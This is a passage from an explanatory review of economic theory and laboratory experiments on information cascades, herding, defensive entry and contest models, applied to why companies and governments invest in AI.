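Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that models like Zhang's imply a firm may benefit from knowing less if rivals can see how much it has invested in research. Rivals would expect a less informed firm to wait, so they would have more reason to go first.

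Firms that have already entered face a similar problem when they decide whether to stop. Ten companies with half-finished AI projects might each receive private progress reports. Stopping would waste what a company has already built, so each carries on unless its reports are very bad. Outsiders therefore see ten active projects whether the reports are excellent or mildly disappointing. Eventually one company's reports are bad enough that it quits. The other nine realise how bad its evidence must have been, consider it alongside their own disappointing reports, and several quit too.

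Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, model a sudden mass exit in three stages. While firms carry on as usual, their information stays private. Then some learn enough to change course, and finally the rest of the market reacts. By the time of the mass exit, the firms have enough information between them to choose correctly, so the loss comes from how long they carried on beforehand. A sudden exit after years of calm can therefore happen without any sudden bad news about the technology.

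Returns can also change while firms are waiting. Peck and Yang's *Investment Cycles, Strategic Delay, and Self-Reversing Cascades* (2009) models investment whose value fluctuates. Cascades of investing and of not investing both eventually reverse. Letting firms delay makes booms shorter and recessions longer than in the same model without delay.

### How the amount of spending reveals information

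The firms in these examples can only enter or stay out. If a firm can spend any amount, and a more confident firm should spend more, the amount shows how confident it is. Suppose the best amount for a firm to spend, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its estimated chance of success. The third firm in the 1992 example entered whether its trials went well or badly. If it could choose how much to spend, it would spend about 0.88 after good trials and 0.57 after bad ones. Later firms could tell from the amount how its trials had gone, so there would be no cascade.

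A few spending levels may not be enough to prevent a cascade, and adding one can even make it start sooner. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider actors whose loss is the square of the gap between their choice and the right one, which is either 0 or 1. If those are the only two options and each signal is right 70% of the time, the first actor follows its signal and has an expected loss of 0.30. If it can also choose 1/2, it does so whatever its signal, because that cuts the expected loss to 0.25. Its choice then reveals nothing about its signal, so everyone after it also chooses 1/2. Similarly, if a company would fund a modest pilot project whether its early trials went well or badly, its rivals learn nothing about the trials from the funding.

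With five evenly spaced options, the first actor would choose 0.75 after a good signal and 0.25 after a bad one, so others could infer the signal from the choice. When signals are weaker, the options must be much closer together for this to work. If signals are right only 51% of the time, 49 options are no better than three, because the options are about two percentage points apart and a signal moves the first actor's estimate by only one point. The middle option is still the closest to that estimate, whichever signal the actor receives.

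Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, accept that fully adjustable spending prevents herds of investment when actors move in a fixed order. But actors can still herd on staying out. If a project has a fixed cost or a minimum size, everyone below some level of confidence spends nothing, so an observer cannot tell slight from deep pessimism.

When investors can also choose when to invest, herds of investment return. In each period, one investor receives a signal, and everyone sees the total amount invested. Each investor can choose any amount but can invest only once. At first, those without a signal wait. If the first signal is good, the investor who received it invests, and the others learn from this that the signal was good. They could wait for more signals and choose the amount more precisely, but they would miss out on returns in the meantime. If those returns are large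 enough, they all invest immediately, and later signals can't change their decisions, even if every one is bad.

This rush can start when good signals outnumber bad ones by only one. It requires two conditions that may not hold for AI companies. The gain from choosing the amount more precisely must be small compared with the loss from delay, and investors must be unable to revise their investment later. A company that sets a new budget every quarter can correct an early mistake, and its rivals may learn something from each revision.

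Chari and Kehoe also let investors tell one another what they know. If the order in which they invest is fixed, investors have no reason to lie, and honest communication can prevent herds. But if they choose when to invest and early investors earn slightly more, herds can occur even with communication. A later version, *Financial Crises as Herds* (Kehoe and Chari 2003), makes a similar argument about market prices. Prices that reflect traders' information prevent herds when the order is fixed, but not when investors choose when to invest.

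### Signals strong enough to end a wrong herd

Smith and Sørensen proved that wrong herds can last only if private signals have limited strength. For example, suppose no trial result, taken alone, could leave a firm less than 25% or more than 75% confident. Once the social belief exceeds 75%, even the worst possible result leaves the firm's estimate above one half.

Now suppose that a firm's own signal can leave it with any confidence level between 0 and 1, though extreme levels are rare. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the probability density of a signal s is 2s if entry is good and 2(1−s) if it is bad. A firm with no other information would put the chance that entry is good at s. If entry pays whenever that chance is above one half, each entry in an unbroken run adds 2 to the odds that entry is good. The odds are 3 to 1 after one entry, 5 to 1 after two and 21 to 1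 after ten, a social belief of about 95%.

If entry is bad, there is still a 9% chance that the eleventh firm's signal is unfavourable enough to keep it out. Its refusal would reduce the social belief from 95% to 33%. The other firms know it saw the same ten entries and still thought entry was more likely to be bad than good, so its evidence must have been very strong.

But correction can take a long time. In this example, the chance that the first ten firms all enter when they shouldn't is about 3%, and for the first hundred about 0.3%. Every such run ends eventually, but very long runs are common enough that the average length is infinite. Other distributions of signals give shorter delays, but a theorem about eventual correction is still of little help to a company that has to decide this year.

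Smith and Sørensen's 2000 model also allows actors to want different things, which can stop learning in another way. Suppose some companies would profit from entering if large models win out and others if small ones do, and outsiders can't tell which companies are which. The share of companies that enters may settle at a level that would be the same whichever kind of model wins out. Companies would still use their own signals and make different choices, but an observer could learn nothing from those choices about which kind will win.

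### Learning from results

Observers can often see the results of other people's choices as well as the choices themselves. If a cascade leads companies to enter a race and lose money, later companies can see those losses and may stay out, which would end the cascade.

Actors can learn from results only about the options somebody has tried. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a choice between an option that pays either 1 or −1 and one that pays either 2 or −2. If early actors choose the first option and it pays 1, everyone may stick with it, and nobody finds out whether the second would have paid 2. Similarly, strong profits from large language models would show that they were worth building, but not whether some neglected approach would have been better.

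The prospect of seeing results gives firms another reason to wait. In Wagner (2018), *Who goes first?*, the first investor's payoff reveals to everyone else whether the investment is good, so each firm would prefer that another take the risk. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how soon the results arrive. In the two-date example, suppose a firm had good news, waited and then saw its rival enter. Entering immediately is worth about 0.245 to the firm. Waiting to see whether the rival succeeds is worth 0.338 before discounting, because the firm then avoids any loss. At a discount factor of 0.9 per period, waiting is slightly better if the result takes three periods, but entering at once is better if it takes four.

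If a period is a year, a rival's profits must therefore appear within three years to be useful to this firm. Slow results postpone learning and also encourage firms to act on one another's choices, because waiting for better evidence isn't worthwhile. In a fast-growing market, many firms may enter before the first entrant's profits are clear.

Observers sometimes see results without knowing what produced them. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, give the example of a pharmaceutical executive who can see how well a competitor's drug performs but not the research strategy behind it. AI developers may be in the same position if they can test a rival's model but don't know how the rival trained it.

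Suppose there are two ways to train a model, and only one is right for the technology. A project succeeds 80% of the time with the right method and 20% with the wrong one. If each developer's private evidence is right 70% of the time and public evidence favours neither method, 70% of developers choose the right one and 62% of all projects succeed. The success rate would be 62% whichever method was right, so no one can use it to work out which method is right.

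Danenberg and Wolitzky find that better private information can make developers' results even harder for others to interpret. When private signals are weak, nearly every developer follows the public evidence, so observers can guess which method produced each result. Strong signals make developers' choices harder to predict, so observers are less able to tell which method produced a result. In a cascade, by contrast, private information has too little effect on what people do.

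### Which of these conditions hold in AI

AI companies choose when to enter, so models that let actors wait fit them better than models with a fixed order. These models can explain why several companies might hesitate for years and then commit within months of one another. But such clustering is weak evidence of a cascade, since a common shock could also produce it. In a model by Gul and Lundholm, discussed by Bikhchandani and colleagues, two actors who can adjust their choices freely act at nearly the same time without any cascade. An advantage from being first would make waiting less attractive, so companies with good news would delay less.

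Adjustable spending helps companies that have already entered learn from one another. They can raise, cut or postpone their budgets, and investors and rivals can see at least the totals. If building a competitive model requires a very large minimum outlay, a company deciding whether to enter must spend at least that much or stay out. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that narrowly decided against entering from one that never considered it.

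Public information about capabilities also makes a cascade less likely. A company that can test its rivals' released models doesn't need to infer from their spending that the technology works. It may still have to guess whether the models will earn back their cost, because revenue arrives sooner than profit, and prices and costs may change before a data centre pays for itself. A cascade is therefore more plausible if it is based on a belief that AI will be profitable than on a belief about what current models can do.

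A cascade is most likely when a decision is large and made only once, private evidence is weak, and profits are years away. A company making its first commitment to frontier development may face all of these conditions. By its fifth annual budget, it has its own results to consider and can revise its earlier decisions.

It is harder to tell whether governments that announce AI strategies are likely to form a cascade. Publishing a strategy is close to a yes-or-no choice, and its results may take years to appear, both of which favour a cascade. But an announcement requires little commitment, so it reveals little about a government's private signals, and other governments have less reason to learn from it.

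## What other reasons make actors enter because their rivals do?

The cascade models leave out competition between firms. Competition directly discourages firms from entering a market, so it can't explain a rush of entry by itself.

### Why rivals normally discourage entry

Economists use contest models to study firms that spend money to win a prize and can't recover the money if they lose. Suppose n equally capable firms compete for a market worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it expects to win Vx/(x+Y). Another dollar of spending adds VY/(x+Y)² to its expected winnings, and the firm stops when that gain falls to one dollar. When all n firms spend the same amount, each therefore spends V(n−1)/n². Each wins V/n on average, so its expected profit is V/n².

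For a market worth 100, the results are:

| Number of firms | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If each firm must also pay 3 to set up a research team before it can compete, a fifth firm can cover that cost, but a sixth can't because it would keep only 2.8. A board that expects five rivals should stay out, even if it is certain that the technology works.

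As its rivals spend more, a firm that is already competing does best to raise its own spending at first, then cut it, and eventually stop. If the others spend 9 between them, its best response is to spend 21. That rises to 25 if they spend 25, falls to 16 if they spend 64, and reaches zero if they spend 100. A rush into a market where rivals are already spending heavily therefore needs another cause.

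### When staying out is expensive

In the contest, a firm that stays out loses nothing, but an established company that stays out could lose a great deal if a rival uses AI to take its existing customers. The following figures apply to both such a company and its rival.

| | Rival stays out | Rival enters |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | 0 | −60 |
| Company enters | −10 | −40 |

Both companies consider AI a poor investment, since even a company that enters alone loses 10. If both enter, each loses 40, because they also have to compete with each other. But a company that stays out while its rival enters loses 60.

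If the company thinks its rival will enter with probability q, entering costs it an average of 10(1−q) + 40q, or 10 + 30q. Staying out costs it an average of 60q, so entering is cheaper when q is above one-third. If q is 20%, entering would cost 16 and staying out 12, so the company stays out. If q is 40%, entering would cost 22 and staying out 24, so it enters.

Neither company has to learn anything about AI for this to happen, since both know all four figures from the start. A rumour that the rival is hiring engineers could be enough to make a company enter, even if the rumour is false. If both companies enter because of such rumours, each loses 40, although both would have preferred that nobody entered.

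The threshold depends mostly on how much the company would lose by missing out. If that loss were 110 instead of 60, the company would enter once it thought its rival was more than 12.5% likely to enter. If the loss were 45, that likelihood would have to be above 67%. A firm with a large business to protect may therefore respond to a small chance that a rival will enter, which a start-up would ignore.

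The rush disappears if one company decides first and the other can see its choice. The first company knows that if it enters, its rival will follow and both will lose 40. If it stays out, its rival has no reason to enter. So both stay out. The two companies go wrong when they can't see each other's choices, unlike firms in a cascade, which start copying because they can see earlier ones. Real companies may be in the same position as these two when they have to order chips and hire staff before they find out what their rivals decided.

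A single optimistic company can also start the rush, even if every decision is public. It would enter first if it expected to make a profit even after its rival followed. The rival would then follow because it would lose 40 by entering but 60 by staying out.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) instead describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. Goswami argues that heavy investment is such a choice for any large firm, because falling behind threatens its existence while overinvesting costs only money.

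That argument gives a firm a reason to enter when its rivals do, but not when they all stay out, because then there would be nobody to fall behind. The example would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the loss of 10 from entering alone became a gain. The company would then enter whatever it believed about its rival, so it would not be herding by Bikhchandani and Sharma's test. Goswami also notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can pay for AI from other profitable businesses, while the labs that build the models face a more serious financial risk. Overinvesting might threaten a lab's existence as much as falling behind would.

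The two games need different remedies. In the one-third example, each company needs only a credible assurance that the other will stay out, because neither wants to enter alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would break a promise to stay out, so an agreement needs enforcement. In some versions of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race to AGI, commitment devices are among the policies that can improve welfare.

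### Why firms might hurry

Defensive entry explains why a company would enter but not why it would do so quickly. The cost of a new technology often falls with time, which is a reason to wait. In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), Reinganum studied two firms that weigh this saving against the profit that the first to adopt can take from the other. The firms commit to their adoption dates in advance and adopt at different times. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole asked what happens when one firm can adopt early to forestall the other.

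In a hypothetical market, being first is worth 80. The cost of entry is 70 in the first year and falls by 10 a year to 30 in the fifth. Whoever comes second waits for the lowest cost and makes 20. Ignoring interest, a firm with no rival would wait until the fifth year and make 50.

A firm with a rival can't safely wait that long. If the rival plans to enter in the fifth year, the firm can enter in the fourth and make 40 instead of 20. The rival can anticipate this and enter in the third year for 30. The firms keep moving entry earlier until the second year, when being first is worth 20, the same as being second. Competition over timing has then removed the whole advantage of leading, which Fudenberg and Tirole call "rent equalization". They prove it for two firms and show that it need not hold for more than two.

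They also found that firms don't always rush. If the two firms could enter together in the fifth year and make 45 each, neither would want to enter alone in the fourth year for 40, so both could wait. Firms race to be first only when they would gain enough by entering before their rival.

But even a small gain from entering early can outweigh the benefit of learning from a rival. In the earlier example of two firms that each hoped the other would go first, waiting was worth at most 0.028 more than entering at once. A bonus of 0.03 for entering in the first period would therefore end the waiting, and firms with good news would commit on their own evidence alone.

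A firm preempts because it expects a rival to enter. Once the rival has taken first place, the firm no longer has a reason to hurry, and in the two-firm example the loser waits three more years for the cost to fall. So preemption alone doesn't predict that one firm's entry will immediately bring in others. It could have that effect if there were several leading positions and a firm that had missed the first still hoped to win another.

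Entry also depends on whether a firm that is behind can catch up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that even a tiny head start can deter every rival if followers cannot leapfrog the leader. If AI developers can overtake one another with each new model, a rival's lead is a weaker reason to stay out.

### A contest model of the AI boom

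*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) applies contest theory to AI spending. Rungcharoenkitkul is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In the model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions, and those that commit capital early gain a head start. They can fund this by borrowing or through circular financing, in which, for example, a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chip maker's products.

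Revenue can sustain the boom if the technology proves productive enough. If it disappoints, firms that borrowed heavily have to sell hardware with few other uses while everyone else is selling, so their losses grow with their debt. Early commitment also makes a bust more likely, and larger booms end in deeper busts.

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's numerical settings to match company accounts and disclosed deals. Under conservative settings, firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. This ratio rises to about three where demand for AI responds less to its price.

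The excess arises because a firm counts revenue taken from a rival as a return on its investment, even though the industry as a whole is no richer for it. In the simple contest above, the prize was fixed, so all the spending was wasteful in this sense. In the BIS model, investment also creates value, so the efficient amount is above zero. The excess is larger when demand responds less to price, because extra computing capacity then attracts few new customers and more of a firm's return has to come from its rivals.

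Firms would overinvest even without an information cascade, that is, even if they all knew how valuable AI was likely to be and learned nothing from one another's spending. The abstract of *The AI investment race* says that stress at one firm could "cascade" to others, but the word there refers to financial losses spreading through loans and shareholdings.

The model assumes a contest, so its figure of 1.5 isn't evidence that AI companies are racing. Rungcharoenkitkul, quoted by PYMNTS in *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*, worries about excessive commitment "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions". The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* likewise says only that the belief that a few companies will dominate "may" partly drive the spending.

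The annual report uses the same kind of model to estimate the industry's surplus, which is revenue minus investment and debt payments. The surplus shrinks as the capital that firms commit between 2025 and 2030 rises from $2 trillion towards $4.5 trillion. It could become negative if AI proves half as productive as hoped and some of the financing disappears. A firm may still have good reason to spend more, because it would fall behind its rivals if it alone cut back.

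### Managers who fear being wrong alone

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models reputational herding, in which managers who care about their standing in the job market may copy other managers and ignore good information of their own.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. A smart manager's private signal is informative, while a dumb manager's is noise. Employers see what both managers did and how the investment turned out, then revise their opinions of the managers, who care only about those opinions.

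Suppose, for example, that each manager has an even chance of being smart or dumb. All smart managers receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and each dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. The investment costs 0.6 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. The first manager gets a good signal. Because she might be dumb, she estimates a 65% chance of success, and she invests.

The second manager then gets a bad signal. It cancels the first manager's good one, so he estimates a 50% chance of success. At those odds, investing would lose his company 0.1 on average. But if he stays out, employers will realise that the two signals differed. Two smart managers would have agreed, so at least one must be dumb. That leaves three equally likely possibilities: only the first manager is dumb, only the second is, or both are. The second manager is smart in only one of these, so his chance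 of being smart falls from a half to a third before the result of the investment comes in.

If the manager invests, employers can't tell what his signal was, because he would have invested after a good signal too. They still think he has an even chance of being smart. So he invests, and his company bears the expected loss.

Being wrong alone would particularly harm a manager's reputation. If he stayed out and the investment succeeded, employers would see only a 13% chance that he was smart. If two managers had honestly followed good signals and then failed, employers would see a 46% chance that each was smart, because the same evidence could have misled two smart people.

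Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required smart managers to make some of the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is necessary only when the odds of success start out exactly balanced. If the investment initially has a 55% chance of success and the managers' signals are independent, the first manager's good signal and the second's bad one again cancel, leaving 55%. The second manager invests because success is more likely than failure and he wants his choice to look right afterwards. But at a cost of 0.6, his company would lose more from a failure than it would earn from a success, so it needs a chance above 60% to profit.

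Concern for reputation doesn't always reduce what others can learn. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that in the special case, when the investment is cheap enough, an owner deciding for herself would copy the first investor regardless of her own signal, while a manager might still act on his. Some managers may also want to stand out. Hirshleifer and Teoh's *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (2003) classifies both reputational herding and reputational "dispersion" as payoff interactions, because one manager's choice changes what another manager gains from his own.

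Reputational herding seems most plausible in AI when outsiders can see that a company invested but know little about its reasons. Once a company sells a model that customers can test, employers and shareholders have better ways to judge its managers. Reputational herding can also keep companies out, because if the first manager stays out, the second does too. It can therefore explain why companies make the same choice, but not why they chose to build AI.

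### Spending to please investors

The desire for a high share price can have a similar effect. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) showed that managers may make the choice the stock market favours even when they have better information than the market.

Suppose a project costs 0.6 and investors think it has a 70% chance of being worth 1. A company runs private trials, which are right 70% of the time, and the bad results lower its estimate to 50%. The project would now lose 0.1 on average, but investors can't see the trials. If companies usually invest whatever their trials show, investors value the project at 0.1 when this company invests. If it stays out, they infer that its trials went badly and add nothing to the company's value. A chief executive who wants a high share price this year will therefore approve the project.

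Other chief executives with the same shareholders would reason the same way. Brandenburger and Polak found that the market's prejudices can prevail however many firms with private information face a similar decision, and that these firms waste more information than profit-seeking firms do when they herd. In the 1992 cascade model, the first firm acts on its own trials, but in this example no firm does.

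These companies are all responding to investors, and each would make the same choice if it were the only one, so they aren't copying one another. A board is copying a rival if it sees the rival's shares rise after a large AI announcement and concludes that investors would reward its own company for one too. A rise in the share price doesn't show that a company spent only to please investors, because they may also bid up a company that spends wisely.

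But investors can change their minds. PYMNTS reported in January 2026 that attention had moved from how much large technology companies were spending on AI to whether the spending was producing lasting growth and profit. If investors start to punish spending, a company that spends to please them should cut back, but one that spends because it fears its rivals may not.

### Imitation for the sake of legitimacy

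Sociologists have another explanation, which depends less on forecasts. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as their leaders try to change them, and described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and ideas to every employer. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads an organisation to model itself on others. The podcast Talking About Organizations, in *Institutional Isomorphism*, describes this copying as a cheap way to cope with uncertainty and avoid standing out in the wrong ways.

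A ministry might have no idea what AI will do for its country's economy, but most neighbouring countries have published AI strategies, and visiting officials keep asking about its own. So it writes one with much the same headings as theirs. This makes it look more like a competent modern ministry, though it is no more optimistic about AI than before and its neighbours' plans don't threaten it.

If a lender had required the strategy, the pressure would have been coercive. If the same consultants had advised every ministry in the region, the pressure would have been normative, and the ministries' strategies could have looked alike even if no ministry had read another's.

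Legitimacy explains declared entry better than it explains costly entry. A strategy document can satisfy an audience as soon as it is published. A company that only wanted to seem modern would not need to build a data centre, because it could appoint a head of AI or subscribe to another company's model for far less money.

### How the motives combine

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, sort theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others they think know more. In rivalry-based theories, they imitate competitors to keep up with them or to limit competition. Cascades belong to the first group and defensive entry to the second. Scharfstein and Stein's second manager is harder to place, because he neither thinks the first manager knows more than he does nor competes with her for customers.

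A company may follow a rival into AI to keep level with it rather than to win. If both make the same bet and it fails, both waste their money but neither falls behind. This suits a company that cares more about not falling behind than about getting ahead. But if a company gains more from a lead than it loses from a lag, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates for firms that already release models, it might do better to bet on something its rival has ignored.

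A rival's entry can give the software company both kinds of reason at once, because it may suggest to the board that the technology works and also threaten the company's market share. Suppose entering costs 55, and success would be worth 100 to the company if it were alone in the market but 50 if it shared the market. After its engineers' poor results, the board estimates a 30% chance that the technology will succeed. If it infers that a rival's trials went well, its estimate rises to 50%. If the technology succeeds and only the rival has it, the company loses 70 from its existing business.

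| Effect of the rival's entry | Expected result of entering | Expected result of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because no rival has entered | −25 | 0 | Stay out |
| Good news only | −5 | 0 | Stay out |
| Competition only | −40 | −21 | Stay out |
| Good news and competition | −30 | −35 | Enter |

If the rival sold in a different country, the board would get only the good news. It would face only the competition if the rival had entered for a reason unrelated to its trials, such as a government subsidy. Neither the news nor the competition would be enough on its own to make the company enter, but together they are. It would therefore be pointless to ask whether the board acted on what it learned or out of fear, and data on who entered and when would not separate the two. Because the last two figures are so close, a director's fear of being the only one who was wrong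 could also decide the matter.

A rival takes customers only if its product works, so good news about the technology makes the rival more threatening. If the board's estimate of success rises from 30% to 50%, its expected loss from staying out rises from 21 to 35. Bad news weakens the case for defensive entry, and if a new report lowered the board's estimate below about 46%, it would stay out even with the rival already in the market. A company keeps spending defensively after bad news only if it still thinks its rivals have a reasonable chance of success.

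## How can herding be measured in experiments and in real decisions?

A list of who entered and when would not show whether the software company's board learned from its rival or feared it. In a laboratory, experimenters can avoid part of this problem by handing out the private signals themselves, so they know when someone ignores one. They can also set up the game so that nobody gains or loses from what the other players do.

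### Guessing which urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the 1992 model into a game for groups of six students. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held one "a" and two "b" balls. The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn, and the students guessed which one it was. Each student in turn drew a ball, looked at it in private, put it back and announced a guess to the group. After the last guess, the experimenters revealed the urn and paid $2 to everyone who had named it. Each group played 15 rounds.

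The reasoning is the same as for the first three firms in the 1992 example. If the first two students each guess A based on their own ball, the chance that the urn is A is 80%. A third student who draws a "b" ball should lower that estimate to two-thirds and still guess A.

Such a decision is possible only when a student's ball disagrees with a clear lead in the earlier guesses. With these two urns, that happened in 56 rounds, and cascades formed in 41 of them, or 73%. Some settled on the wrong urn, as the theory predicts. If students go by their own ball whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the two guesses that start a cascade point to the wrong urn one time in five.

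Students were therefore often willing to give up their own evidence, but the game could not show how they reached that decision. A student who counted the earlier guesses, added her own ball and went with the majority would have made the same choices as one who calculated the probabilities. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to distinguish the two and found little support for rational updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated and extended the work with 227 people. Fewer than 10% managed every step of reasoning needed for a rational decision.

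A cascade can form even when people do the arithmetic wrong, as long as they abandon their own evidence once enough others have chosen the opposite. How much contrary evidence it takes to make them do so therefore matters more than whether they calculate correctly.

### How readily people follow

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments to measure herding. He compared players' choices with those that would have earned the most money on average, rather than with those a perfectly rational player would make. For each combination of earlier choices and private signal, he estimated from the data how often the signal was wrong. To earn the most, a player should go against her signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. When following others would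 have earned more, most players stuck to their own signal, and Weizsäcker calculated that they earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in this calculation. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the results, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. In situations that few players encountered, luck could make those estimates badly wrong. The three researchers instead used the true figures on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, a dataset that overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95%.

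The bias was still present, but smaller than in Weizsäcker's analysis. When following others was more profitable than following their own signal, players did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in his analysis. They went against their own signal more than half the time once it had a 61% chance of being wrong, compared with 68% in his. In those cases where following others was more profitable, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them, close to the 93% they earned when their own signal was the better guide. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same researchers found hardly any bias.

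Even the smaller bias would make cascades start later than in the model and contain more information. In the 1992 example, the third firm saw two others enter but got poor results in its own trials, and it put the chance that entry was good at 57%. That is enough for a rational firm to enter, but the typical player in these experiments followed others against their own evidence only once that chance reached 61%. A firm that behaved like that player would stay out, and later firms would learn from this that its trials had gone badly.

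How much people follow others also depends on what they are deciding. In the experiments in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (Dvorak and Fischbacher, 2024), participants relied on their own preferences in a matter of taste and on other people's choices in a task with a correct answer. Whether an AI model will earn back its cost has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but what kind of company the directors want to run is closer to a matter of taste.

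### Counting copied choices as evidence

People who put too little weight on others' choices may still join long herds, and Eyster and Rabin (2010) explain why. They modelled people who understand that others act on information but forget that those others were also watching someone, and who therefore treat every choice as an independent signal. When a hundred diners go one after another to the same restaurant, a naive observer infers a hundred favourable signals, while a rational one infers about two. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) give the similar example of a consumer who thinks every buyer of a popular new product had separate evidence that it was good.

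The software company's board would make this mistake if it thought its three rivals' entries justified a social belief of 93%, rather than the correct 75%, when the rivals had been watching one another. The gap grows as more firms enter. After ten entries in a row, the rational belief is still 75%, or odds of three to one that entry is good, but a naive observer would put the odds at almost 4,800 to one.

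In the 1992 model, naive and rational firms make the same choices, so researchers cannot tell them apart from data on who entered. They differ in how reliable a public report must be to change their choices. A report that is 57% reliable is enough to end a rational cascade. After ten entries, a naive firm with disappointing trials would ignore any report that was less than 99.9% reliable.

Eyster and Rabin also studied a setting in which rational people always end up with the right answer. Each person receives a signal, which may be weak or very strong, then chooses a number between 0 and 1 that reveals how confident she is. A rational person needs to combine her own signal only with the last number chosen, because that number already reflects all the earlier signals. A naive third person counts the first person's signal twice, once from the first choice and again because it influenced the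 second. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times, although each counts her own signal only once. If the first few signals are misleading, later evidence may never outweigh them.

In their simulations, 11% of naive players who chose tenth were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of rational players. If large errors are penalized heavily enough, naive players can even do worse than people who see nobody else's choices. This cannot happen to rational players, because on average they always gain from watching others.

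This was a theoretical paper, and the authors accept that their extreme version of naivety makes some wrong predictions. They also think it is compatible with Weizsäcker's result. A person can give too little weight to each choice she sees and still go wrong by treating all of them as independent. For example, suppose signals are right 70% of the time and someone gives each observed choice half the weight of her own signal. Two entries would exactly cancel her unfavourable signal, so she would hesitate where a rational person would enter. After ten entries she would be 97% confident that entry was right despite that signal, when only 57% confidence would be justified.

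An experiment by Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, in *Fragility of information cascades*, supports this combination. A poorly informed group guessed in sequence, and better-informed players then saw those guesses before making their own. The better-informed players had signals strong enough that they should always have followed them, even against a cascade. When their signals contradicted a cascade, they broke it only about a third of the time, and only about 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. When the experimenters asked players for their beliefs, confidence rose with the number of identical guesses, even though the later ones carried no new information.

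In their 1992 theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch expected modest news to reverse a cascade. These players were harder to sway, so a long run of entries that continues after bad news could still be a cascade. Its continuation is therefore weaker evidence of another motive than the theory implies.

### Professional traders

Most of these players were students risking a few dollars. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran the urn game with 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and 54 students at the University of Maryland. A correct guess was worth $4 to a professional and $1 to a student. Some groups could gain money, while others started with a sum they could lose.

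The students and professionals made 1,647 decisions. In 441 of them, a rational player would have gone against her own ball, and the players did so in 245, or 56%. Of those 245 guesses, 55 were wrong. Among those 441 cases, students went against their own ball 61% of the time and professionals 49%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The professionals did worse than the students by the textbook calculation, but they guessed correctly about as often. Part of the reason is that the calculation assumes earlier players made no mistakes, and the professionals who guessed early made more mistakes than the students did. After two guesses of A, a third player with a "b" ball should put the chance of urn A at 67% if the first two players were reliable. Once Alevy and colleagues allowed for the errors players made, the figure fell to 59% among the students and 51% among the professionals,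 so a professional who followed her own ball and guessed B was almost as likely to be right as one who guessed A.

Unlike the students, the professionals were also more likely to follow when the players before them had made sound decisions in earlier rounds. In the version of the game with less informative balls, 8 of the professionals' 66 cascade decisions were wrong, compared with 25 of the students' 99. The rate at which professionals joined wrong cascades fell from 13% in the first three rounds to 2% in the last three.

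Both groups had trouble when most signals pointed to one urn but the stronger evidence pointed to the other. In the version that tested this, urn A held six "a" balls and one "b", while urn B held five "a" and two "b". An "a" ball is very weak evidence of which urn it came from, but a "b" ball is twice as likely to come from urn B. After two "a" balls and one "b", urn B is therefore the better guess, with a probability of 58%. Players chose correctly in 44% of such cases, compared with 81% when counting the signals gave the right answer. A board could make the same error by giving ten companies' entries, each based on thin evidence, more weight than a single refusal by a company that had done thorough trials.

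The professionals' results do not give a herding rate that applies to technology companies. Even within a subgroup of 28 traders who answered questions about their work, day traders were much more likely to join a cascade than those who held positions overnight. The game also had no competition, no shareholders and no uncertainty about how accurate the signals were.

### Experiments outside the laboratory

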